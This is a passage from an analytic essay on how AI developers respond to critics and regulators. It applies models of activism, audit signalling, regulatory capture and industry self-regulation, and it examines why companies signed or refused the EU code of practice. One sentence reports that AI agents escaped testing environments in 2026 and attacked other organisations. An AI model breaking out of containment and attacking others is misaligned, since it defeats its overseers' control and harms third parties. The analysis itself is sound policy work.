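Most critics of AI developers can't impose a penalty themselves. They rely on what *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) calls private politics, in which an activist presses a company directly to change its practices. The activist's power comes from the possibility that the public will take its side. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) adds that a campaign can hurt a company by attracting politicians, which creates a risk of regulation. A campaign that began outside government can therefore reach the officials a company hopes to persuade.

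Some officials will not side with the critics. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that politicians like to be associated with well-known technology executives, and that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date. Officials who accept that dismissal will think less of the critic and no worse of the company. Many safety complaints are also too technical to attract public support.

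Companies sometimes act before a campaign reaches them. Baron and Diermeier describe how the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, persuaded the retailer Home Depot to phase out wood from old-growth forests and then prepared advertisements against its rival Lowe's. Lowe's agreed to the group's demands before any of the advertisements ran. In AI, one person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought voluntary safety policies were partly meant to show policymakers that companies were building the technology thoughtfully.

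But a company that expects trouble could instead hire more lobbyists or attack its critics. Conceding early only helps if the critics then leave it alone. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company gains nothing from an early concession to activists who can't commit to stopping, since they then ask for more. This may be a serious problem in AI safety, where dozens of critics act independently and none can promise that the others will be satisfied.

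Whether a company gives in also depends on the price. In the same model, it agrees to a demand when

π(x₀) − π(x_D) ≤ r + h

The left side is the cost of agreeing, which is the company's profit under its current practices, π(x₀), minus its profit after the change, π(x_D). The right side contains the reward for agreeing, r, and the harm from refusing, h.

Policy ambition raises h, the harm a company suffers if it refuses its critics. Suppose critics want Northlake to test its models for longer, which would cost €4 million. Agreeing would earn it praise worth €1 million and spare it attacks that would do €2 million of harm. That total of €3 million is less than the cost, so Northlake refuses. If it would also lose €2 million worth of influence over a bill by refusing, h rises to €4 million. Agreeing is then worth €5 million, so Northlake agrees.

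Critics can also lower the cost of agreeing. Baron (2012) distinguishes activists who threaten companies from those who cooperate with them and use their own expertise to find beneficial changes. If a researcher showed Northlake how to run the longer tests for €2 million, the company would agree even if it had no legislation to worry about.

On the other hand, a company that gives way may attract further demands. Activists have to carry out a threat only if the target refuses, so threatening a company that will probably give in is likely to take less effort. In a simple version of Baron and Diermeier's model, the harm that activists threaten is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the company is the responsive kind. Raising p from 50% to 80% quadruples the threatened harm. The Rainforest Action Network targeted Ford rather than General Motors, partly because Ford's chairman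 seemed sympathetic, even though General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly.

A developer that responds to criticism may therefore receive more of it than a rival that never responds, so the number of complaints against a company is a poor measure of how badly it behaves. The prospect of more criticism also gives a company that wants to shape policy some reason to appear stubborn to activists but reasonable to officials, which is difficult when both groups read the same announcements.

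### When accepting an audit tells a lawmaker something

A costly signal is an act that informs observers because a careless company would find it too expensive to imitate. Outside audits may be an example. Suppose half of AI labs are careful and half are careless, and a lawmaker can't tell which are which. Accepting an audit costs a careful lab 1 and a careless lab 5, because the auditors will find much more to fix at the careless lab. The lawmaker listens to labs that accept and ignores the rest.

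The result depends on how much a lab values being heard:

| Value of being heard | Careful lab | Careless lab | What the lawmaker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accepts and gains 2 | Declines, since it would lose 2 | Which labs are careful |
| 6 | Accepts and gains 5 | Accepts and gains 1 | Nothing |
| 0.5 | Declines, since it would lose 0.5 | Declines, since it would lose 4.5 | Nothing |

Economists call the outcome at 3 a separating equilibrium because the two kinds of lab act differently. The outcomes at 6 and 0.5 are pooling equilibria, in which both kinds act alike.

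The outcome at a value of 6 assumes that the lawmaker will hear labs with an even chance of being careless. Suppose instead that she requires a two-thirds chance that a lab is careful. If every lab accepted an audit, she would hear none of them, and accepting would be a waste of money. In the stable outcome, all the careful labs and half of the careless ones accept, so two-thirds of the accepting labs are careful, and she hears five in six of them. For a careless lab, a five-in-six chance of winning 6 is worth 5, exactly what the audit costs it. Accepting an audit is still evidence that a lab is careful, but weaker evidence than at a value of 3.

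#### When labs can buy access

If labs can instead get a hearing by making political donations, each lab will choose whichever route costs less, as long as the hearing is worth that cost.

| Value of being heard | Price of access | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Accepts the audit and gains 2 (paying would gain it 1) | Pays and gains 1 |
| 6 | 2 | Accepts the audit and gains 5 (paying would gain it 4) | Pays and gains 4 (the audit would gain it 1) |
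| 3 | 0.5 | Pays and gains 2.5 (the audit would gain it 2) | Pays and gains 2.5 |

If a hearing can be bought at a price of 2, the careful lab keeps accepting audits because they are still its cheapest way to get one. When being heard is worth 6, the careless lab stops accepting audits, since it can now buy a hearing for 2 instead of going through an audit that costs it 5. Audits become informative again. But the careless lab still gets a hearing, so the lawmaker benefits only if she notices which labs paid and discounts what they tell her.

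At a price of 0.5, the careful lab also gives up audits, and the lawmaker learns nothing. Raising the value of being heard from 3 to 6 wouldn't change this, because paying would still be cheaper than an audit.

In general, audits are informative when the value of being heard or the price of buying access, whichever is smaller, lies between 1 and 5. Policy ambition therefore makes a company's safety behaviour informative only within a range. A company with little interest in a bill won't pay for an audit, while even a careless company will accept one if it has a great deal at stake.

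All the leading AI developers now have a lot at stake in legislation, so being heard is probably worth far more to them than what they spend on a speech or a published policy. Careless companies have reason to make these gestures too, so they reveal little about which companies are careful. Officials who want to know would have to look for steps that a careless company would still find too expensive, such as delaying a profitable model until outsiders had tested it.

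#### Two weak points in the example

Cheap access to lawmakers displaces safety signals, such as audits, only if money buys something close to belief or the company doesn't need to be believed. Suppose earned access is worth 3 to a careful lab, but bought access is worth only 2 because a lawmaker who takes a donor's call doubts what she hears. Even if buying access costs only 0.5, the lab gains 1.5 by paying and 2 by accepting an audit, so it chooses the audit.

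The other is the gap between 1 and 5. If a lab can choose its own auditor, restrict what the auditor sees and keep the findings secret, a careless lab might also get through for 1. Officials could then learn nothing about a lab's safety from its acceptance, however much the lab valued being heard. An official who wants to learn from audits has to examine their terms as closely as which companies accept them.

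Laws can create a similar gap for written promises. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, to communication in which a speaker can stay silent but can't lie. California's SB 53 moves safety frameworks away from cheap talk by penalising large developers that break their own. A careless developer now risks a penalty if it copies a careful rival's framework and doesn't follow it, although the penalty is small for a company of its size.

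### Regulatory capture

A lawmaker who correctly judges that a lab is careful can still end up with a bad law, because the lab may use her trust to get rules that serve its own interests. This is a form of regulatory capture.

The broadest definition of capture, which *Law Proofing the Future* takes from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, OpenAI would have captured Congress if its call for national rules had any effect. Wei and colleagues count it as capture only if industry influence causes an outcome that harms the public interest. This excludes good laws that a company lobbied for and bad laws that officials wrote without industry's help.

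Most discussion of capture in AI follows an older theory by the economist George Stigler, in which established companies support strict rules, such as licences, because these keep out new competitors. But the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to limit competition. One said that developers were not yet trying to do this because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is much weaker now that OpenAI's products earn billions of dollars a year.

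*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies are probably not the main danger. It says they have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, though large ones have exploited existing rules. It predicts that many groups whose work AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and doctors, will pressure any central regulator. Capture need not involve corruption in any of these cases.

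The evidence that capture has happened is much weaker than the evidence that companies are trying to influence policy. Most of the experts interviewed in early 2024 did not think that American AI policy had been captured. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 news articles and found 249 instances of methods that can lead to capture. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around existing law. They say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that showing a rule matches a company's wishes is not enough to establish capture. Officials may have wanted the same rule for their own reasons.

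Credibility on safety also brings a risk that the company will set the agenda for regulation. In 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence. Several worried that voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were in effect setting that agenda. A company can use a safety framework both to answer its critics and as the first draft of a law. It then has a reason to accept criticism that fits the law it wants and ignore the rest. One interviewee complained that the focus on generating text and images left police and military uses of AI unexamined, so a developer could answer every complaint about its chatbot without addressing those uses.

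If a company responds selectively in this way, its record will look better to critics who share its view of the main risks than to anyone else. A fair test of responsiveness should therefore include criticism that would be awkward for its own legislative proposals.

A company's self-interest in a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good. Companies that have paid for a change often want their competitors to pay for it too. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network, its chief executive offered to call two rival banks and urge them to do the same, according to Baron and Diermeier. Citigroup stood to gain from the calls, but the environmental group accepted the offer because it would gain too.

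The audit example shows the difference between a good rule and a captured one. Suppose Northlake is a careful lab that already pays 1 for audits. A law requiring audits would add nothing to its costs, but its careless rival would have to pay 5. Northlake has a selfish reason to lobby for the law, but the public also benefits if the audits find dangerous faults. Now suppose the rival is a careful start-up of ten people, which would pay 5 only because it has no staff to deal with auditors. The same law would then protect Northlake from a competitor without making anyone safer. Northlake's motive is the same in both cases, so officials will learn more by asking who would bear the cost of the rule, and why, than whether Northlake is sincere.

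## What studies of other industries show

Five developers and four months of European enforcement are too little evidence to test the political explanation statistically. Older industries offer much more. Researchers have followed hundreds of boycotted companies to see whether politicians avoided them, and thousands of chemical plants to see whether a voluntary code made them pollute less.

### Boycotts and access to politicians

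Criticism reduces a company's political influence only if politicians react to it. In *Blacklisted Businesses*, McDonnell and Werner (2016) examined how politicians treated American companies after activists had called a boycott. They measured the share of a company's campaign donations that politicians returned, its appearances at congressional hearings, and its government contracts. Boycotted companies did worse on all three. McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's publication, that returned donations almost doubled and that a boycott cost a company about $167 million in contracts in one quarter. Few companies sell that much to the government, so a handful of large contractors may account for most of the loss.

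McDonnell and Werner (2015) describe their method in detail in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, an earlier version that covers only donations. They searched the six largest American newspapers for boycotts between 1990 and 2007 and found 203 targeted companies with complete financial records. They matched each one with a company in the same industry, of similar size and standing, that had not been boycotted. They compared how the two groups' figures changed between the quarter before the boycott and the quarter after it. This removes influences that affected both groups alike, such as an approaching election.

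The share of donations that politicians returned roughly doubled, rising by 1.6 percentage points, but they still kept about 97% of the money. The figure probably understates the damage, because some companies stop giving before politicians can turn them down.

The increase was concentrated in certain kinds of boycott and company:

| What differed | Returned donations rose for | Rise in percentage points | No significant rise for |
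|---|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Boycotts with two or more articles | 3.4 | Boycotts with one article |
| Issue | Issues that voters named among the country's most important problems | 2.1 | Other issues |
| Company's standing | Companies outside *Fortune* magazine's "most admired" list | 2.9 | Companies on the list |
| Industry | Unregulated industries | 1.8 | Regulated industries |
| Publicity afterwards | Companies that issued no press releases about their good works | 2.1 | Companies that issued at least one |

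About 70% of the boycotts appeared in only one article, so most had no detectable effect on donations. But the contrasts in the table are less certain than they look, because McDonnell and Werner compared each group with companies that nobody had boycotted, not with the other groups. The result for one group can be statistically significant and the result for another narrowly miss significance even if the true effects are similar.

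The result for regulated industries fits poorly with the political explanation, which implies that criticism should most hurt the companies most exposed to government. McDonnell and Werner suggest that politicians already know regulated companies well and have settled opinions of them. AI regulation is new, so officials' opinions of AI developers are probably easier to change.

The study also found no evidence that companies regained access by giving in to their critics. About 23% of the companies publicly accepted the boycotters' demands, and their returned donations rose by an amount just short of statistical significance. Companies that refused saw no significant rise. Conceding may have confirmed that the complaint was justified, or companies may have conceded only to the most damaging boycotts. The study can't separate these explanations, and its sample of companies that conceded is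 small (fewer than 50).

If AI developers are similar, Northlake could lose access after a widely reported scandal on a subject that worries voters. A researcher's complaint about its tests for biological weapons would probably do it no harm unless newspapers reported it. Northlake's easiest defence would be a press release about its good works, which would not change what it does.

The reaction also depends on which party holds office. McDonnell said that Democrats accounted for most of the returned donations, perhaps because voters already associate Republicans with business. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 may therefore have made criticism more damaging to companies' standing in Congress than it was a year earlier.

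Companies can also respond to a boycott by changing how they seek influence. *Into the Dark*, a follow-up study by McDonnell and Werner, found that boycotted companies gave less through their political action committees, while their chief executives gave more personally and the companies spent more on lobbying. In *Q&A*, an interview with Brooks, Werner explains that companies at the time had to disclose lobbying only every six months and in very general terms. He and McDonnell saw a similar rise in personal donations from people who shared a chief executive's surname and address.

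A count of OpenAI's corporate donations would likewise miss the personal gift that its president and his wife made to Leading the Future, although nothing suggests that criticism prompted it. More importantly, the growth in lobbying suggests that politicians may have kept listening to these companies while avoiding being seen with them. Politicians return donations because they fear embarrassment, and they may still believe what the company tells them.

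### Cleaning up to keep a law away

A company may also respond to critics to give them less reason to seek a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest in which consumers can obtain regulation but must first pay to organise.

As a simplified example, suppose a law requiring outside tests of Northlake's models would be worth €10 million to the public, and campaigners would have to spend €4 million to get it passed. The campaign would bring a net gain of €6 million. If Northlake voluntarily introduces tests worth €6 million, the law would add only another €4 million. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the campaign would no longer be worthwhile.

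| Cost of the campaign | Voluntary tests needed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| €1 million | Worth €9 million |
| €4 million | Worth €6 million |
| €10 million or more | None |

Northlake does more testing when its critics can organise cheaply, though always less than the law would require. The public is no worse off in this example, because the money it saves on campaigning makes up for the reduced testing. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, self-regulation benefits some people and harms nobody.

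They then used data on toxic chemical releases to test whether companies behave this way. They measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups, since a larger membership makes it easier to organise. Companies released less as membership rose.

Membership is an indirect measure, though, because people who join conservation groups may also buy from cleaner companies, work for them or complain to existing regulators. Innes and Sam (2008) note that a company might also cut pollution voluntarily to attract fewer inspections, avoid future liability, prevent boycotts, or encourage stricter standards that would raise its rivals' costs. Lyon adds in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a sign of inefficient production, in which case reducing it saves money.

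A company that hopes to prevent a law wants officials to believe the problem is under control, while a company that wants stricter legal standards for its rivals has to persuade officials that it isn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for binding rules, so a safety improvement at either company is weak evidence that it hopes to prevent such rules.

The model predicts that developers that do oppose new rules will make real improvements while a law is likely but not certain. They would have less reason to make voluntary changes if Congress stopped the states from regulating AI without replacing their laws, or if a strict law became inevitable. In the second case, they would still have reason to make changes that prepared them to comply.

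### Who joins a voluntary code

Trade associations rarely police their own members. Nash observes that they have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control. The American chemical industry was one of these in the 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade.

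In 1989 the chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. No outsider had to check the results, and the association expelled nobody for falling short. One of its board members said the programme lacked enforcement.

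King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme worked, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. By 1996, 160 of the companies were members.

Total emissions would have been a misleading measure, because large plants pollute more than small ones and some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated

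relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

A plant that emitted 130 units when similar plants would emit 100 scored badly, even if it was small. King and Lenox put the plants' scores on a common scale and combined them into a score for each company.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. Large companies, well-known ones and those that made little besides chemicals were also more likely to join, and these had more to lose from the industry's bad name. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis.

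The finding that Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant. This comparison can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the study, and most members had belonged from the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress, but not the claim that it slowed them down.

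The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the ten years, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry was improving mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

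The study criticised the industry, which seems to have responded. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The research can't explain all of the improvement, because the programme was already moving towards outside verification, according to the original paper.

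AI safety frameworks have the same weakness as the first version of Responsible Care, which is that each company sets its own standards. If developers formed an association that required only such a framework, then based on the chemical study, we would expect adverse selection, with careless companies joining because membership would make them look like everyone else.

The EU code of practice is different because a regulator that can impose fines supervises its signatories, so a careless company has less to gain from signing. The chemical study therefore gives no reason to suspect that the code's signatories are the worst performers.

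### When companies keep their promises

Some companies do carry out voluntary commitments. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when this is more likely, using a sample of American industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act. Plants followed through more often when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

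Surveillance and threats therefore had different effects. Suppose Northlake promises to test every model before its own engineers use it. If inspectors regularly ask for the test results, Northlake risks getting caught if it breaks the promise. If an official instead threatens Northlake with a fine until it makes the promise, and then moves on to another company, Northlake can avoid the fine without keeping the promise.

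Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut pollution when they faced a greater threat of regulation. This can be consistent with Short and Toffel's finding, because Maxwell and colleagues measured emissions, while Short and Toffel measured whether plants carried out a commitment. A threat of regulation can make companies act, and it can also lead some to make empty promises in the hope of escaping it.

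The plants in the study chose whether to make a commitment, and those that volunteered without pressure may already have been more conscientious. This could explain part of the finding about threats. That choice is less of a problem for the finding about surveillance, since regulators usually watch the plants they trust least. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

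This evidence gives reason to doubt Meta's promise to Brussels of two-click reporting, because Meta made it under threat of a fine and because of the company's record on financial advertisements in Britain. But the promise is binding, and anyone can check it by counting the clicks. A promise to test AI models thoroughly would be much harder to check, so confidence in it would depend more on continued inspection and on the company's past conduct.

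### How far the findings apply to AI

These studies cover boycotts, factories and chemical plants, and frontier AI differs from all of them in at least four ways.

#### There are only a few companies

A small group of companies should find it easier to regulate itself. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the harm from a failure often falls on the whole industry, which tempts each company to leave the effort to others. In a group of five, the others would notice if a company did this, and each company has a large share of the industry's reputation to protect.

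The American nuclear industry is an encouraging example. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members and could turn to a government regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown.

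Regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so they lost little by being cautious. AI developers compete fiercely, and one that delays a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Being few in number is therefore unlikely to make AI developers cautious unless a regulator also pushes them to be.

#### The harms are hard to measure

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because American law made plants report their toxic emissions. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI harms have no standard measure comparable to pounds of arsenic released. The worst harms that critics fear are also rare or have never happened, so a lack of accidents doesn't show whether a developer has been careful or lucky.

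This makes it easier for a careless developer to hide behind a voluntary code, so the warning about unchecked codes probably applies more strongly to AI than it did to chemicals. The evidence that a threat of law produces real change applies less strongly, because chemical companies had to reduce emissions that the public could look up, whereas an AI developer might satisfy legislators with a well-written document while changing little about its conduct.

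#### Officials depend on companies' expertise

The loss of access that McDonnell and Werner found would probably be smaller in AI, because officials may keep inviting a criticised company whose knowledge they need. A congressional committee that wants to hear from a retailer can easily find one that nobody is boycotting, but it has far fewer choices if it wants to know how developers train the most capable models.

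Their 2015 paper also describes a study by Hiatt and Park of genetically modified plants, a technology that resembles AI more closely. Protests made regulators less likely to approve these products and more reliant on outside signs of legitimacy, such as support from powerful companies in the industry. A company with influential allies may have suffered less from criticism, though expert knowledge did not make these companies immune to it. An AI developer might likewise seek endorsements from customers, universities or other technology companies instead of doing what its critics ask.

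#### Products change quickly

King and Lenox had ten years of data on plants that often used the same equipment for years, but AI developers can replace a model within months, and a test that was hard for one model may be very easy for the next. A company could keep every promise in an old safety framework while ignoring dangers that only its newer models pose.

King's account of successful programmes includes a regular forum in which members and others can negotiate new rules, which helps rules keep pace with change. Inspection has to keep pace too. An air-quality inspector who returns to a factory after a year will probably find the same chimneys, but an AI inspector could find a model that did not exist on the previous visit. Short and Toffel's finding about surveillance should still hold for AI if officials check each important new model. The AI Office will find that difficult because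 its compliance staff is small.

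## The EU code of practice: why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

In July 2025 all five developers had about three weeks to decide whether to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice. This makes their reactions easier to compare than usual, because companies usually face different critics at different times. Companies could also sign the code's chapters separately, so one that objected to the copyright rules could still accept the safety rules.

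### Who wrote the code

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, which took nine months. They revised the text several times after comments from model providers, civil society groups and other experts. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety chapter's chairs said they expected only 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties under the AI Act. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 training operations might soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most capable ones.

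All five developers were in that small group. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The safety chapter was therefore as relevant to Meta as to Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What each chapter requires

The transparency chapter comes with a form on which a provider records the technical information that Article 53 of the Act requires.

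Signatories of the copyright chapter promise to adopt a policy on copyright and to follow these rules:

- They collect web content only where they have lawful access to it, without getting around paywalls.
- They keep their crawlers (programs that gather web pages) away from sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent pirates.
- They obey machine-readable signals by which owners refuse to let AI developers use their work.
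- They take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works.
- They give copyright owners a contact point for complaints.

The safety and security chapter is much longer, with ten commitments. In practice, a signatory goes through these steps:

1. **Write a framework.** The company sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it (Commitment 1).
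2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory for every model, as CSET lists them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights (Commitment 2).
3. **Analyse them.** It tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. After release it keeps monitoring the model (Commitment 3).
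4. **Decide whether to go on.** It compares the results with limits it fixed in advance, leaving a safety margin. It may develop, release or use the model only if the risks are acceptable (Commitment 4).
5. **Add protections.** These include safeguards on the model's behaviour and security against theft (Commitments 5 and 6).
6. **Report to the AI Office.** By the time of release, the company normally has to submit a report that justifies its decision and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test (Commitment 7).

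The remaining commitments cover responsibility within the company, serious incidents and record-keeping.

Suppose Northlake divides hacking ability into three levels. A level 1 model can help a beginner with a known attack, a level 2 model can find new flaws in ordinary software, and a level 3 model can break into a well-defended network by itself. Northlake's framework allows it to release a level 2 model with filters but never a level 3 model. Its newest model reaches level 2 in tests, but the testers had only three weeks, and the model might do better with improved tools. Because of the safety margin, Northlake can't assume the model is safely below level 3. It has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or keep it off the market.

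Northlake chose those levels itself, which is the main weakness of the chapter. CSET points out that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, although fixing the limits in advance makes it harder to relax them just before a release. A careless company could set loose limits and stay within them.

The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

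| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Two other provisions affect how companies deal with critics. When a signatory updates its framework, it must include a changelog explaining how and why, which could help show whether criticism caused the change. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

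A signatory therefore helps some of its critics examine it, but everyone else gets much less information, and a critic outside the company may never see the changelog. According to CSET, companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the European market, and then only as much as managing the risk requires.

### What a signature buys

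Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and that their openness earns them "increased trust". It also said that a company acting in good faith would not necessarily have broken the code if it had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing.

The effect on fines is less definite. The Commission has to take commitments under the code into account, but Article 101 doesn't specify a discount. A signatory could reasonably expect a smaller fine if it had mostly kept its commitments, but might get no credit if it had ignored them.

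Signatories also gain some influence over how the code develops. According to the European Commission, they have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and share any new text with signatories. This should appeal to a company that wants to shape policy, since it can argue for its preferred reading of the rules before the Commission starts a formal case.

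Companies that do not sign must report their safety measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing them with those in the code. Meta might therefore have to explain its practices by comparing them with the code it rejected. The European Commission has also warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about how they comply.

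A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time. Meta could have signed in 2025, seen how the AI Office interpreted the code, and left if its fears proved justified. Leaving would have attracted bad publicity, as refusing to sign did.

### Three weeks in July

OpenAI announced on 11 July, the day after the code was published, that it would sign if the EU approved the text as it stood. It used the announcement to promote its plans to expand in Europe. The French developer Mistral AI also supported the code early, although its chief executive had just joined the heads of more than 40 European companies in asking Brussels to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years.

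On 18 July, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first. The same day, Meta's Joel Kaplan wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. He also predicted that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and harm European businesses that wanted to build on them, and cited the European companies' letter in support.

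Anthropic announced on 21 July that it would sign, and said the code reflected principles of transparency, safety and accountability that it had long supported. Google followed on 30 July, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the Act and the code risked slowing Europe's development of AI. He was particularly worried about departures from existing copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

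xAI announced a day later that it would sign only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Google and Meta had similar complaints about the code, but Google signed it and Meta refused, so what a company said about the code is a poor guide to whether it signed. Google may have thought it could pursue its objections more effectively as a signatory, or it may have valued the legal benefits more.

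By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. The 21 included Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere and IBM, as well as large American developers. The first list, in August 2025, had 26 names. Companies can withdraw, but the Commission does not explain on the list why there are now fewer names.

Meta still has not signed the code, and neither have the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their absence is roughly what we would expect if the political explanation were right. A Chinese company that offers its models for download may have few European assets for the Commission to penalise, and it has little hope of shaping European law. But this is weak evidence, because the companies may have other reasons, such as not wanting to share technical details with a foreign authority.

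### Why copyright explains xAI's choice but not Meta's

A company that objected only to the copyright rules could sign the other two chapters. One that also disliked the documentation rules could sign the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. A company that opts out of a chapter loses that chapter's benefits and has to show compliance in another way.

xAI's choice fits its stated reasons. It complained about copyright and about burdens on innovation, and it left out the two chapters that cover copyright and general documentation. Meta's refusal needs another explanation, because it turned down the safety chapter too. Northlake might reject all three chapters because of a copyright dispute if they came as a package, but the Commission did not offer them as a package.

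That leaves several possible reasons for Meta's decision. One way to test them is to look for other companies in a similar position.

| Possible reason for refusing | Another company in a similar position | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright lawsuits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | Signed all three chapters |
| Models that anyone can download | Mistral AI | Signed all three chapters |
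| Long conflict with Brussels | Google | Signed all three chapters |
| Hope of help from Washington | OpenAI | Signed all three chapters |
| Control by founders | Google and xAI | Google signed all three, xAI signed one |

None of these reasons can explain Meta's refusal by itself, since each also applied to a company that signed at least the safety chapter. But the reasons were stronger for some companies than for others, and several together could have persuaded Meta to refuse.

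#### Legal uncertainty

Kaplan's complaint has some basis in the text. Signatories agree that officials should interpret every commitment in light of the code's purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks, so a company can't easily defend itself with a narrow reading of one sentence. Many duties also require "state-of-the-art" methods, so what a company has to do will change as the field advances.

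The chapter may also extend further than the Act in some situations, because it covers a model's whole life, including development before release. After AI agents escaped from tests in 2026 and attacked other organisations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that break out of a testing environment. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, but most of the Act's duties begin when a provider puts a model on the market. A company that hasn't signed the chapter could still dispute that it had to manage risks during development, which signatories have already promised to do.

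But refusing the code didn't give Meta much certainty either, because it now has to design its own way of complying and persuade the AI Office to accept it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which can afford equally good lawyers, all decided that signing was worth the risk.

#### Open models

In July 2025 Meta was the best-known American advocate of releasing weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. This makes it hard to comply with the safety chapter, under which a company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks become unacceptable. Meta can take down its own copy of Llama but can't recall the copies on other people's computers. It also can't see how those people use the model, which makes monitoring harder.

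The drafters made some allowance for open models. A signatory no longer has to protect a model against theft once its weights are public, and publishing the weights counts as one way to give outside evaluators access. Mistral, which also publishes weights, accepted these terms.

Meta's later behaviour makes this explanation less convincing. Meta released its first Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). If open weights had been the main obstacle, Meta could have signed the chapter once its leading models were closed, but it was still not on the Commission's list in September. Open weights may still have mattered in 2025, and they could matter again, since Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version.

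#### Copyright lawsuits

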